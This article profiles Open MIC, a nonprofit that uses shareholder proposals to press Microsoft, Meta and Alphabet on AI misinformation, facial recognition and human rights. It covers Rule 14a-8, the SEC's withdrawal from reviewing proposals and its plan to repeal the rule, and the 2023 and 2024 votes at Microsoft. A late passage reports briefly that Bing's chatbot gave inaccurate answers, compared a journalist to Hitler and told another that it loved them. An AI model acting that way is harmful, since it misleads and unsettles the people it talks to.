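# Open MIC: shareholder campaigns on AI risk at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet

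## Open MIC, its partners and the rule they rely on

Open MIC, short for the Open Media and Information Companies Initiative, is a nonprofit organisation based in Canada and the United States that presses technology companies through their shareholders. Its main tool is the shareholder proposal, a request from shareholders that a company must, under certain conditions, put to a vote at its annual meeting. From 2023, Open MIC and several investors used such proposals to ask Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) to report on misinformation and disinformation from generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Misinformation is any false information, and disinformation is false information spread to deceive.

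The votes are advisory, so a board does not have to act even if a proposal wins a majority. Companies have to hold these votes only because of a federal regulation, Rule 14a-8. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed to repeal it.

### The organisation

Michael Connor, a former Wall Street Journal reporter and ABC News producer, led Open MIC from its founding in 2007 until late 2025. That December, Open MIC (2025) announced that Connor's deputy, Audrey Mocle, had taken over as executive director. Mocle is a lawyer in Toronto who used to run the human rights programme at the Royal Bank of Canada. Connor remains as senior adviser and project director, and Open MIC's *Staff* lists only the two of them.

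Open MIC's mission has changed with the industry. The Tides Center, a charity that used to house the project, once described it in *Fiscally Sponsored Project* as working for "vibrant and diverse media". Open MIC's stated aim is now corporate accountability "in the deployment and use of digital technologies". It currently works on AI and workers' rights, privacy, AI-enabled disinformation, the environmental effects of data centres, and AI with both civilian and military uses.

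It is harder to establish how much money Open MIC has. It is a fiscally sponsored project, so it operates under the legal and tax status of a larger charity, and its income and spending are reported within that charity's tax return. The sponsor was the Tides Center for many years and is now Global Impact, together with Global Impact Canada. The nearest thing to a budget is what the funders disclose. The Ford Foundation gave $175,000 in 2011 for a framework that would let shareholders measure the responsibility of media companies. Its two-year grants grew from $180,000 in 2017 to $300,000 in 2023, and it approved another $300,000 for 2025 and 2026. Park Foundation's *Grants Awarded* lists a further $50,000 a year from 2022 to 2024.

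Two funders supplied roughly $200,000 a year at the time of the AI misinformation campaign. The total is higher, since Open MIC's *Partners & Funders* also lists the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Wallace Global Fund. Open MIC is still a very small organisation, which matters because disputes over proposals have begun to move into court.

### Why it needs investors

Only a shareholder can file a proposal, so a nonprofit with little or no stock can research a subject and draft the text but needs an investor to file it. To win votes, it also has to reach pension funds and asset managers, which are more likely to listen to a fellow investor than to a campaign group.

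Open MIC has been a lead filer, a co-filer and a supporter in different campaigns. The lead filer submits a proposal and speaks for it, co-filers formally submit it too, and supporters help to draft or promote it without filing. Open MIC filed a proposal at Interpublic, an advertising group, over the handling of reproductive health data by the group's data broker. It co-filed one at Amazon with the Adrian Dominican Sisters on the removal of products and reviews. In 2025 it supported two investment firms that asked Alphabet how it would reconcile its climate goals with its data centres.

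Open MIC names Arjuna Capital as lead filer of the 2023 AI misinformation proposal at Microsoft, with Azzad Asset Management, Ekō and Open MIC itself alongside. Arjuna is a small wealth manager that has long filed proposals in its own name, and it contributes that experience and its clients' shares. The two had already worked together in 2020, when they organised proposals asking Alphabet and Facebook to nominate a director with expertise in human or civil rights.

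Azzad, which invests according to Islamic principles, also brings shares. It has worked on censorship before, leading proposals about the apps Apple removes from its store in China. Ekō, formerly SumOfUs, is an online campaigning organisation that contributes mostly publicity and a large membership. Vancity Investment Management, which belongs to a Vancouver credit union, joined later, in the 2026 campaign at Alphabet.

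### Exxon's suit against Arjuna

Investors who file a proposal can be sued over it. In January 2024, the month after the Microsoft vote, Exxon Mobil sued Arjuna and Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group, over a proposal that the oil company cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. Companies that want to keep a proposal off the ballot normally write to the SEC's staff, but Exxon went straight to a federal court in Texas. In its complaint, quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Exxon court challenge to Arjuna shareholder proposal survives dismissal* (2024), Exxon accused the two of wanting to disrupt its fossil fuel business "regardless of the benefits, costs, or the world's needs". It also called the SEC's process "flawed" and open to abuse by activists with very few shares.

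Arjuna and Follow This withdrew the proposal and promised not to refile it. Exxon continued its lawsuit. The court dismissed the claims against Follow This, a Dutch association, for lack of jurisdiction, but held that the promise not to refile did not end the case against Arjuna. According to Posner, in *Court calls a halt to Exxon case against Arjuna*, the case ended because Arjuna made a much stronger pledge, promising "unconditionally and irrevocably" never again to submit a proposal on greenhouse gases or climate change to Exxon's shareholders. Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the suit as moot on 17 June 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Suit Targeting Activist Group Arjuna Tossed by Judge* (2024) reports that Pittman also threatened to take away the law licence of Arjuna's lawyer if the firm or an ally repackaged the proposal.

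The court never ruled on whether Exxon could have excluded the proposal, but Arjuna permanently gave up a right and had to pay lawyers through several rounds of argument after it had conceded. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought ordinary liability insurance might well not cover such costs. The dismissal set no precedent against Exxon's tactic, so other companies remained free to try it, as Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Case Dismissal Leaves Path for More Suits to Toss ESG Bids* (2024) pointed out.

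Arjuna kept working on AI despite the suit, which might have deterred a firm less willing to fight. The pledge covered only one company and one subject, and the case was still open when shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on the misinformation proposals that spring.

### From filing to vote

A filer starts by proving ownership. Rule 14a-8 accepts any of three combinations:

- at least $2,000 of the company's shares, held for at least three years
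- at least $15,000, held for at least two years
- at least $25,000, held for at least one year

The SEC set these levels in 2020. Before then, it required shareholders to have held $2,000 or 1% of the shares for one year. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold, and each may submit only one proposal per meeting, with a limit of 500 words. The deadline is usually 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. A company sends this document to its shareholders before the meeting, with every proposal and the board's recommendation on each.

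Then the two sides may talk. The filer has to offer times for a meeting, and the talks are often the main purpose of filing, because a company can get the proposal withdrawn by promising something. Open MIC describes one such case at Apple. A proposal for fuller reporting on removed apps won nearly 32% of the vote in 2022. Azzad and its partners filed again, Apple agreed to disclose the number of removals and the reasons for them, and the investors withdrew the proposal in 2023 without a second vote. The Interpublic filing ended similarly, with a public statement on data practices.

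If talks fail, the company may try to exclude the proposal. The rule allows this on thirteen grounds, including that the proposal deals with ordinary business operations, duplicates another proposal, or asks for something the company has already substantially done. The company must explain its reasons to the SEC at least 80 days before it files the proxy statement, and it bears the burden of proof.

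Until recently, the company would also send a no-action request, asking SEC staff to agree not to object if it left the proposal out. The filer could respond, and the staff then replied with a short letter. *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, by Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues, traces this practice back to 1947. The letters were never binding, since only a court can settle whether an exclusion is lawful, but most companies included a proposal when the staff declined their request.

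A proposal that survives goes into the proxy statement, usually next to the board's argument against it. The filer or its allies can respond with an exempt solicitation, a public letter filed with the SEC that urges shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their votes. Open MIC filed one at Alphabet in 2024. Large investors also get voting recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, which sell them. A favourable recommendation from either firm greatly helps a filer that can't afford to canvass thousands of institutions.

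Under the rule, whether a proposal on substantially the same subject may be resubmitted depends on the total vote at the meeting, which is the votes for the proposal as a share of votes for and against, across all classes of shares. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) considerably raised the share required.

| Votes on the subject in the past five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Before the 2020 change |
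|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 3% |
| Two | 15% | 6% |
| Three or more | 25% | 10% |

A company may exclude a proposal that falls short if the latest vote took place within the past three calendar years.

These thresholds are much harder to meet at companies with multi-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others and founders usually hold the high-vote shares. If insiders cast 60% of all votes and oppose a proposal, it needs 62.5% of everyone else's votes to reach 25% of the total. This is one reason campaigners also quote an independent vote, an estimate of support among outside shareholders that leaves out the insiders' high-vote shares, although it doesn't count under the rule.

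### The SEC steps back

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most no-action requests. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2025) attributes this to a backlog after the federal government shutdown and to what the staff considered a sufficiently extensive body of past guidance. The policy covered the season from October 2025 to September 2026. The staff would still consider requests arguing that a proposal was improper under state law. If a company declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal on any other ground, the staff would send a letter of "no objection" without examining the argument.

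On 14 August 2026 the staff ended both the exception and the letters. In *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, Keel, May and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, think this second step changed little in practice because the letters had never involved any review. They note that companies must still give 80 days' notice.

The November 2025 change mattered more. Lewis and colleagues, who petitioned on behalf of pension trustees and investor groups, report that companies weighed how likely each filer was to sue and found it easier to exclude proposals from small shareholders. They say AI proposals also suffered because the subject was too new for past staff letters to offer much guidance. Six filers went to court to get their proposals onto the ballot.

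The petitioners have a stake in the outcome, but they concede, against their own case, that many companies printed proposals they might lawfully have left out because they did not want to risk a lawsuit. SEC chairman Paul Atkins was more positive about the change. In a July speech quoted by Brady, Breheny and colleagues in *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process*, he said that "the world did not end" when the staff stopped replying. That is true, but it is little help to a filer who met every requirement and could not afford a lawyer.

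### The proposal to repeal the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. It argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency in Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the provision on soliciting shareholders' votes. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, Atkins (2026) argues that which matters shareholders may vote on is a question of corporate governance, which belongs to the state where a company is domiciled.

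Lewis and colleagues had argued the opposite before the SEC published its plan. They read Section 14(a) as a broad power to regulate proxy statements for the protection of investors, and they cite SEC releases from 1976 to 2022 that relied on it. The two sides disagree about what the rule does. If it lets investors learn what their fellow shareholders mean to raise and vote on it by proxy, it looks like the regulation of proxy statements that Congress authorised. Atkins sees it as deciding what shareholders may vote on, and on that reading the SEC's authority is in doubt. The releases show that the SEC used to believe it had this authority, which is some evidence that it does but would not settle the matter in court.

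On separate policy grounds, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) contends that many of the rule's original justifications never proved true or have weakened, that the rule draws the agency into judgments about state law, and that it has kept states from developing their own rules. Atkins expects states that compete for companies to create sensible frameworks. Investors fear that competition, and Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report warnings of a "race to bottom", in which states attract companies by giving shareholders less.

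The SEC estimates that repeal would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule, and cites research that associates the passing of a governance proposal with an abnormal share-price return of 1.3%. The objection seems fair, but the research supports Open MIC's case less than it might appear to, because it covers proposals that passed and that dealt with matters such as how directors are elected. It does not measure the value to shareholders of a report on AI misinformation, let alone of a losing vote on one.

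Two related changes would limit shareholders' alternatives. Shareholders could still solicit votes with their own proxy materials, at their own expense. But an amendment to Rule 14a-4(c) would let management vote the proxies it holds on proposals not listed on the company's proxy card, unless a shareholder ticks a box to refuse. A separate proposal would end the filing of exempt solicitation notices, which Open MIC used at Alphabet.

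The SEC had made no final decision by the start of December 2026. Public comments closed on 20 November, and McRitchie expects a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Webb and Gambetta's sources think lawsuits could then put the repeal on hold. For now, Rule 14a-8 still binds companies, and McRitchie wants Congress to press the SEC to keep applying the existing rule to any proposal already submitted.

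## Campaigns on facial recognition and human rights, and research for investors

Before it campaigned on generative AI, Open MIC spent years criticising technology companies for selling surveillance tools to police and immigration agencies while publishing statements in favour of human rights. In most of these campaigns, it asked a company for a report. In a few, it asked a company to stop selling or developing a product, and shareholders gave those much less support.

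### Three proposals at Microsoft

In June 2021 investors filed three proposals at Microsoft. Open MIC formally filed none of them. According to its *Shareholders Say Microsoft's Business Practices are Undermining Privacy, Perpetuating Racism*, it organised two with Investor Advocates for Social Justice (IASJ), a nonprofit that represents religious investors, and supported the third.

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, asked for an independent report on how well Microsoft applied its human rights policies to its products and its dealings with government agencies. It cited the company's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Department of Defense, and its sales of surveillance technology to the New York police. Another order, the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, asked whether Microsoft's lobbying matched its stated principles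 on AI, human rights and racial justice. Harrington Investments wanted a ban on selling facial recognition to any government body.

Microsoft had stopped selling facial recognition to US police in 2020, but had not committed to doing the same for other agencies. Its board opposed the ban. In Tech Brew's *Pushback against facial recognition tech is spilling into shareholder meetings* (2021), Microsoft's general counsel called the ban a "blunt prohibition" that would deny public agencies beneficial uses of the technology. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft shareholders meeting* (2021) reports that the company also objected that the ban would cover Windows Hello, its biometric login for computers.

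Narrower wording could have fixed the login problem, but the disagreement over beneficial uses was more fundamental. Jennifer Lee of the American Civil Liberties Union, which backed the ban, argued that facial recognition endangers privacy and civil liberties "regardless of its inaccuracies", so more accurate software would not have resolved her objection.

Shareholders voted on the ban and the lobbying report at the same meeting on 30 November 2021. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2021) reports support of 4.05% of the total vote for the ban and 38.04% for the lobbying report. Support for the ban fell below the 5% needed for resubmission, so Microsoft could keep similar proposals off its ballot for about three years.

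The text of the lobbying proposal, in PRI's *Lobbying activities at Microsoft*, also accuses the company of lobbying against a bill that would have barred governments from using facial recognition until it was equally accurate for people of different races, ages and genders. Many shareholders who would not stop Microsoft selling facial recognition were apparently willing to ask whether the company was lobbying against its own principles.

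The sisters filed the lobbying proposal again in August 2022 and withdrew it that November, after Open MIC and its partners reached an agreement with Microsoft. According to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022), the company promised to disclose more about its lobbying, its positions and how they fit its policies. It also promised to give a board committee "the opportunity" to review that fit every year. The sisters had sought more in their proposal, namely a public report with a plan for dealing with any contradictions.

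### The human rights assessment

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary withdrew the human rights proposal before it reached a vote, after Microsoft agreed in October 2021 to commission an independent assessment. According to Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment*, the law firm Foley Hoag would design the report's structure with Microsoft but keep "editorial control" of its contents, and the report would come out in 2022. The filers expected it to cover at least 16 active contracts with ICE and US Customs and Border Protection.

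Microsoft planned a narrower review. In its announcement that October, it ruled out "a review of all the specific contracts we have in place today". Foley Hoag reviewed no individual contracts, citing their confidentiality and number. The proposal had named Defense Department contracts, but the firm also left out the military after Microsoft executives argued that including it would make the work too broad. The firm discussed this with roughly twenty civil society representatives, many of whom were disappointed.

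The report was also late. In May 2023 Open MIC (2023) complained that Microsoft had moved the release from late 2022 to March and then to the end of June. Michael Connor, Open MIC's director, asked whether the company was altering the report to play down bad results. He offered no evidence of that, but the timing was still a problem because investors who disliked the report might have had only days to file again before the 29 June deadline for new proposals. Microsoft released the report in June.

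Smith, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, examined what Microsoft licensed to US police and immigration agencies. They interviewed more than fifty people, including one from Open MIC. Their standard was the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that distinguishes three ways in which a company can be involved in harm:

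- It causes the harm through its own activities, and should stop and help to remedy it.
- It contributes to harm that others also bring about, and should end its contribution and help to remedy the harm.
- Its operations or products are directly linked to harm through a business relationship, in which case it should try to reduce the harm but has no duty to remedy it.

The assessors found no case in which Microsoft caused harm. Where an agency merely licensed Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, they thought the company was at most directly linked to harm, and saw good arguments against even that. They did find a direct link in the case of the New York police's Domain Awareness System, which combines live camera feeds, licence plate readings and arrest records. Microsoft built the system jointly with the department, which was to receive 30% of the revenue from selling it to other customers.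 The assessors called the question of whether Microsoft also contributed to harm in this case "a close one".

Open MIC supported the recommendations but not the reasoning behind them. Its main criticism, in *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, is that the assessors never cited the B-Tech Project, the UN human rights office's guidance on applying the principles to technology. Under that guidance, a company's contribution to harm depends on how far it enabled the conditions for it, how far it motivated customers to use a product harmfully, and whether it ignored risks it knew or should have known about. Open MIC also rejected the assessors' comparison of cloud platforms to the parts of a bridge or the paper in a book.

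The assessors did use a similar test, which they took from John Ruggie, whom their firm had helped to draft the UN principles. The test is how far a business "enabled, encouraged, or motivated" a harm. But when Smith and colleagues applied it to police systems, they ruled out encouraging and motivating, and treated enabling as grounds only for finding a direct link to the harm. Elsewhere they accept that Microsoft's products make surveillance and privacy abuses easier. Under the B-Tech guidance, enabling a harm counts towards finding that a company contributed to it, and a company that contributed has a duty to help remedy the harm. Open MIC's criticism is therefore persuasive for the New York system, but weaker for ordinary cloud licensing, because almost any general-purpose product enables some abuse.

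The report ends with 23 recommendations, mostly things that Microsoft "should consider". They include supporting remedies where it had helped build police systems and responsibility was unclear, referring to human rights in government contracts, and assessing its military business after all. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary led a new proposal at Microsoft in 2025. A briefing supporting it, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, found no public confirmation that the company had carried out the military assessment.

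### Amazon, Axon and the boards of Alphabet and Facebook

Harrington filed proposals at Amazon about its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for three years before turning to Microsoft, and reported more support each year. Open MIC's work at Amazon focused on "customer due diligence", the principle that a company should know who its customers are and make sure they won't use its products to violate people's rights.

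In 2020 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, IASJ and eight co-filers asked Amazon's board for an independent review of the company's due diligence on customers. Open MIC supported the proposal, which Amazon tried and failed to keep off the ballot. Two proposals in 2021, one on customers' use of Amazon's technology and one on Rekognition's effect on civil and human rights, each won 42% of the independent vote, according to Open MIC. IASJ filed the due diligence proposal again in 2023, on behalf of the American Baptist Home Mission Society, and Open MIC ran digital advertisements urging shareholders to support it. Amazon faced 18 shareholder proposals that year, a record for any company.

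Open MIC's history of its campaigns gives no vote totals for the 2020 and 2023 proposals. The 42% can't be compared directly with the 38% at Microsoft, which is a share of the total vote. The filers asked Amazon again in 2023, so it evidently had not satisfied them by then.

Open MIC itself filed a proposal at Axon, which makes Tasers, asking the company to abandon its plan to build AI-assisted drones armed with Tasers for use in schools and other public places. Open MIC argued that Axon's leaders had disregarded the company's own safeguards and exposed investors to serious risk. The proposal won nearly 14% of the independent vote in 2023, which Open MIC considers strong for a first attempt. That was more than the 4% for the proposed facial recognition ban at Microsoft, but well below the votes for proposals requesting reports.

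Shareholders seem much more willing to ask management for information than to overrule it on a product. The Axon vote is weak evidence for this because the company, the year and the method of counting all differ. The two Microsoft votes of 2021 are better evidence because the same shareholders voted on both proposals on the same day, though the subjects were not identical.

In 2020, Open MIC organised proposals with Arjuna asking Alphabet and Facebook, now Meta, to nominate at least one board candidate with "a high level of human and/or civil rights expertise". A director takes part in the company's decisions, whereas a report usually comes after them. But founders with high-vote shares could decide the outcome at both companies, and Open MIC's history of the campaign mentions no resulting nomination.

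Proposals in 2021 also asked Home Depot and the advertising group Omnicom for outside investigations of whether their spending on social media helped to finance hate speech, disinformation and voter suppression. Investors were thus treating disinformation as a business risk two years before the AI proposals, though they were pressing companies that paid for advertisements.

### Settling or going to a vote

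A filer who withdraws a proposal gets a promise from the company but gives up the publicity of a vote and most of the leverage. At Microsoft, the promise led to a public document of more than fifty pages, which included a finding against the company on the New York system. A losing vote could not have guaranteed that. But the filers withdrew without securing a review of the contracts they cared about most, and afterwards they could only complain or file again.

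Their coalition was in a stronger position when it settled the lobbying proposal, because 38% of the vote had already gone against management and Microsoft could expect a similar result if it refused to negotiate. The Apple campaign on removed apps also reached an agreement after a sizeable vote. Two cases don't prove that the votes produced the settlements, and Microsoft had also settled the human rights proposal without a vote. Still, a proposal that loses with a respectable share of the vote can return the next year, and the 4% for the facial recognition ban was too low for that.

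The specificity of a promise matters at least as much. In the 2021–2022 season, Open MIC joined a coalition against concealment clauses, which stop employees from speaking about workplace harassment and discrimination. According to Open MIC, Whistle Stop Capital, an investment firm in the coalition, withdrew its proposal at Salesforce after the company said it would extend the protections of California's Silenced No More Act to all its US employees. Employees can tell whether Salesforce has kept that promise, but it is much harder to tell whether Microsoft's assessment was good enough, because Microsoft promised an independent report without specifying its scope or the standard of judgement.

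The same campaign also won majority votes at IBM (65%) and Twitter (69%). These were again requests for reports. Investors may also need less persuading about concealment clauses, which affect a company's own staff, than about the rights of people under police surveillance.

### Research and policy work

Open MIC also writes for regulators and for investors who may never file a proposal. It made its economic case most clearly in a December 2022 comment to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. Open MIC argued that companies profit from collecting consumer data and securing it poorly, while the wider economy bears the costs. Most shareholders hold diversified portfolios, so they bear those costs through their other holdings. On this view, a pension fund can rationally support a proposal that lowers one company's profits. The argument works only if the losses elsewhere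 are larger than the profits, and it is hard to put a dollar value on lost privacy.

In August 2022 Open MIC, Access Now and Heartland Initiative wrote to the SEC about ESG funds, which claim to weigh environmental, social and governance factors. Audrey Mocle, then Open MIC's deputy director, said technology stocks were overrepresented in these funds because of their low carbon emissions and high returns, even though many of the companies had poor records on governance and on digital and labour rights. The three organisations wanted the funds to disclose how they weigh each factor.

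Open MIC turned to AI policy in July 2023, when it and several investors filed a comment with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. They argued that long-term investors need to be able to trust AI and the companies behind it, and that this trust requires government-imposed guardrails. This implies that a company's voluntary report is at best a partial substitute for regulation, which is a significant concession from a group that works through shareholders.

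Open MIC wrote a brief on low-wage work with the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors. *Dehumanization, Discrimination and Deskilling* argues that surveillance technology, algorithmic management, automated hiring and displacement by AI are making these jobs worse. It identifies more discrimination, less autonomy and lower job quality as the results, according to Open MIC's summary. The brief extends the concern with surveillance from policing to the workplace.

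*Artificial General Intelligence: What Are We Investing In?*, a March 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, advises investors to doubt two promises about artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Open MIC says the technology's developers and backers promise both huge financial returns and a solution to all the world's problems. By the reasoning Open MIC gave the Federal Trade Commission, a shareholder could collect those returns and still lose overall if the technology did enough damage to the rest of the portfolio.

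In 2026 Open MIC published an article on AI and information integrity, based on a webinar it held that March. The article covers how platforms' incentives, automated advertising and generative AI together spread unreliable content. On 19 June Open MIC released a brief on US AI law and what it means for investors.

In another 2026 brief, Open MIC argues against multi-class shares at AI companies. It warns that SpaceX, by going public with such shares, is preparing the way for a few insiders to control transformative technologies "without any oversight". That phrase is too strong, since regulators and courts can still act, but outside shareholders do lose the power to outvote insiders. Open MIC had seen this at Meta, where the proposal on concealment clauses won 62% of the independent vote but still failed.

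## Microsoft: the 2023 and 2024 votes on AI misinformation

Each Microsoft share carries one vote, and Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2024) puts insiders' holdings at 0.00% of the company. Unlike at Meta, where founders have control, the total vote therefore shows fairly directly what outside investors think. Open MIC and its partners took their AI misinformation proposal to Microsoft first, in 2023, and won about a fifth of the vote. They won a slightly smaller share in 2024.

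### What the filers asked for

The filers announced the proposal on 12 July 2023 in Open MIC's *Microsoft Investors Demand Answers on Misinformation and Disinformation Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. Arjuna, the lead filer, acted for Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and the bassist and co-founder of the rock band Nirvana. According to Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence's Mis- and Disinformation Problem*, two charitable foundations, Meyer Memorial Trust and Marguerite Casey Foundation, joined Open MIC, Ekō and Azzad as co-filers.

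They wanted the board to publish a report within a year and update it annually. In a letter to shareholders that November, Arjuna Capital's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2023), the firm divided the request into three parts:

- an assessment of the risks to Microsoft and to society from false information that generative AI produces or spreads
- the steps Microsoft planned to take against those risks
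- an evaluation of whether the steps worked

Microsoft already published a good deal about its policies, so most of the later argument was about the third part.

The proposal's first sentence gives "Microsoft's ChatGPT" as an example of generative AI, but OpenAI made ChatGPT. Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and had built its technology into the Bing search engine. Open MIC got this right in an article before the vote, *Shareholders Demand Transparency from Microsoft on Material Risks of AI-Powered Disinformation* (2023). This matters because the filers' legal argument depends on which company's product generated the falsehood. Microsoft would be responsible for false answers from Bing's chatbot, but OpenAI would be primarily responsible for those from ChatGPT, which would affect Microsoft's shareholders mainly through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

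### The case for a report

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. The filers argued that this protection may not apply when a company's own AI writes the text. They quoted Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, as saying that it does not shield companies from the consequences of "their own actions and products".

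This is a reasonable reading of the law, but without immunity Microsoft would only be exposed to lawsuits, which plaintiffs would still have to win. The filers noted that experts were still debating how defamation law applies to AI. The argument is also strongest for false claims about real people. One of Arjuna's examples was a law professor wrongly named in an AI-generated list of scholars who had sexually harassed someone. A false claim about voting may do far more public harm without giving anyone grounds to sue.

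The filers made two financial arguments. They said Microsoft had rushed out its AI version of Bing after six months of testing and was risking its reputation for short-term profit. They also applied Open MIC's earlier argument about diversified portfolios to the damage that misinformation does to the economy. As evidence, Arjuna cited a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. A brief dip costs a pension fund very little, and Arjuna did not claim that Microsoft's software had made the image. Microsoft's shares returned 32.3% in the year to June 2024, against 24.6% for the S&P 500, so investors had little sign that releasing Bing so quickly was hurting the company.

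Still, the filers were asking Microsoft to assess the risk, so they did not need to prove that it was large. Investors can't tell whether the problem is serious unless they know how often Microsoft's products produce falsehoods.

Open MIC described three dangers to democracy. Generative AI makes false content cheaper and quicker to produce, it helps online marketers aim that content at particular audiences, and the belief that fakes are everywhere makes people distrust accurate information too. More than fifty elections were due in 2024. Open MIC said AI-generated content had "possibly swayed" recent elections in Slovakia and Argentina.

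The evidence against Microsoft itself was thinner. Only three of the ten examples in Arjuna's letter were about Bing's chatbot. In one, Washington Post reporters found about 10% of its answers inadequate or inaccurate. The other two, in which the chatbot compared one journalist to Hitler and told another that it loved them, were disturbing but not really misinformation.

### The board's answers and the first vote

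The board recommended a vote against the proposal. In a reply that the technology news site GeekWire printed in full, it argued that Microsoft already reported enough. The company filed reports under the European and Australian codes of practice on disinformation, and the latest European one, from September 2023, covered generative AI. It had also promised an annual transparency report on how it governs AI, with the first due before June 2024. The board added that Microsoft would attach a cryptographic record to images from Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer so that people could check whether AI had made them.

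The filers had also accused Microsoft of eliminating "its entire AI ethics and society team" in March 2023. The board did not deny this, but said the closure affected seven people, after other members of the team had moved into user research and design. It said nearly 350 people still worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Those numbers are good evidence that Microsoft had not abandoned the work, but they are less reassuring about the employees' worry that no dedicated team would now make sure the company's AI principles shaped its products.

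The board called its programme against misinformation "longstanding and effective". The filers had asked for evidence that it was effective, but the board's reply mostly listed activities. Arjuna dismissed the promised transparency report as apparently "a repeat" of earlier documents, although Microsoft had not yet published it.

Novoselic presented the plan as Proposal 13 in a video at the annual meeting on 7 December 2023. He said Microsoft had "raced forward" without appropriate guardrails. Brad Smith, the company's president, described its staff training and pre-release product reviews. He added that the public also wanted a legal framework for all companies, and he and Open MIC agreed on that point.

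Microsoft reported that the proposal received 21.16% of the total vote. It ranked third among the nine shareholder proposals that day, just behind one on tax transparency. Open MIC quotes Responsible Investor, a trade publication, as calling the result "impressive" for a first attempt. The proposal failed, but its support was well above the 5% that the filers needed to resubmit it.

### Whether the campaign produced the transparency report

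Microsoft released its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* on 1 May 2024, less than five months after the vote (Appel, 2024). The campaign may have influenced the release, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

The dates don't support that. Smith promised the report in *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint that Microsoft published on 25 May, seven weeks before the filers announced their proposal on 12 July. "Microsoft is committing to an annual AI transparency report," he wrote, in a passage that MeriTalk quotes. In its foreword to the report, *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, Microsoft traces the document to a commitment of July 2023. Microsoft (2023) dated that commitment 19 July, a week after the filers' announcement, but it repeated the promise Smith had made in May. Microsoft may have received the proposal before 12 July, since the filing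 deadline was 29 June, but there is no sign that it had the proposal by 25 May.

The campaign could still have influenced what went into the report. In the short version of its July commitment, Microsoft promised to cover its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI and did not mention misinformation. By the autumn, when the board had a shareholder proposal to answer, it was telling investors that the report would deal with AI-generated misinformation. The published report included a section on "information integrity risks". The proposal may have helped to secure that section, but Microsoft was already reporting on the subject in Europe and could hardly have ignored it in a year of so many elections. Open MIC claims only that the report touches on issues the filers had raised, and it acknowledges that Microsoft did not present the report as a response to them.

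### What Open MIC thought of it

Open MIC found the report useful on how Microsoft organises its AI work but weak on results. Microsoft disclosed that employees had flagged more than 300 potentially harmful uses of its products in 2023, but not what they were or how many were confirmed by managers. It announced 30 responsible AI tools without explaining what each did. It described how it looks for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), but not how often they occur.

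Microsoft also reported that its responsible AI staff grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023 (Nguyen, 2024, *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*). This is another measure of effort, and investors still could not tell from it whether the products' output had become more accurate.

Open MIC did praise one case study. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Microsoft Designer generated harmful content in 12% of test scenarios. After Microsoft adjusted the safety settings, the figure fell to 3.6%. Open MIC liked that an outside organisation had done the testing, that Microsoft had published the numbers, and that readers could see how the company responded to a bad result.

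The test is a good but limited model for the third part of the filers' request. It covered a single app, and "harmful content" is a wider category than misinformation. The percentages also come from NewsGuard's scenarios, and ordinary users could make quite different things with Designer. To learn whether Microsoft was improving, investors would need someone to repeat much the same test every year. Open MIC asked for this sort of year-over-year comparison.

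Open MIC's complaint about jailbreaks is harder to satisfy. How often a jailbreak succeeds depends heavily on the testers' skill and persistence, so a single percentage could mislead investors unless Microsoft explained the test in some detail. Open MIC also warned that Microsoft might be increasing the risk of misuse by outlining its methods for finding jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with this complaint.

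### The second vote

Open MIC, Arjuna and Ekō filed the proposal again in July 2024, with an identically worded request. Microsoft's board opposed it again, and this time could cite a published transparency report and an agreement among technology companies to combat deceptive AI in that year's elections.

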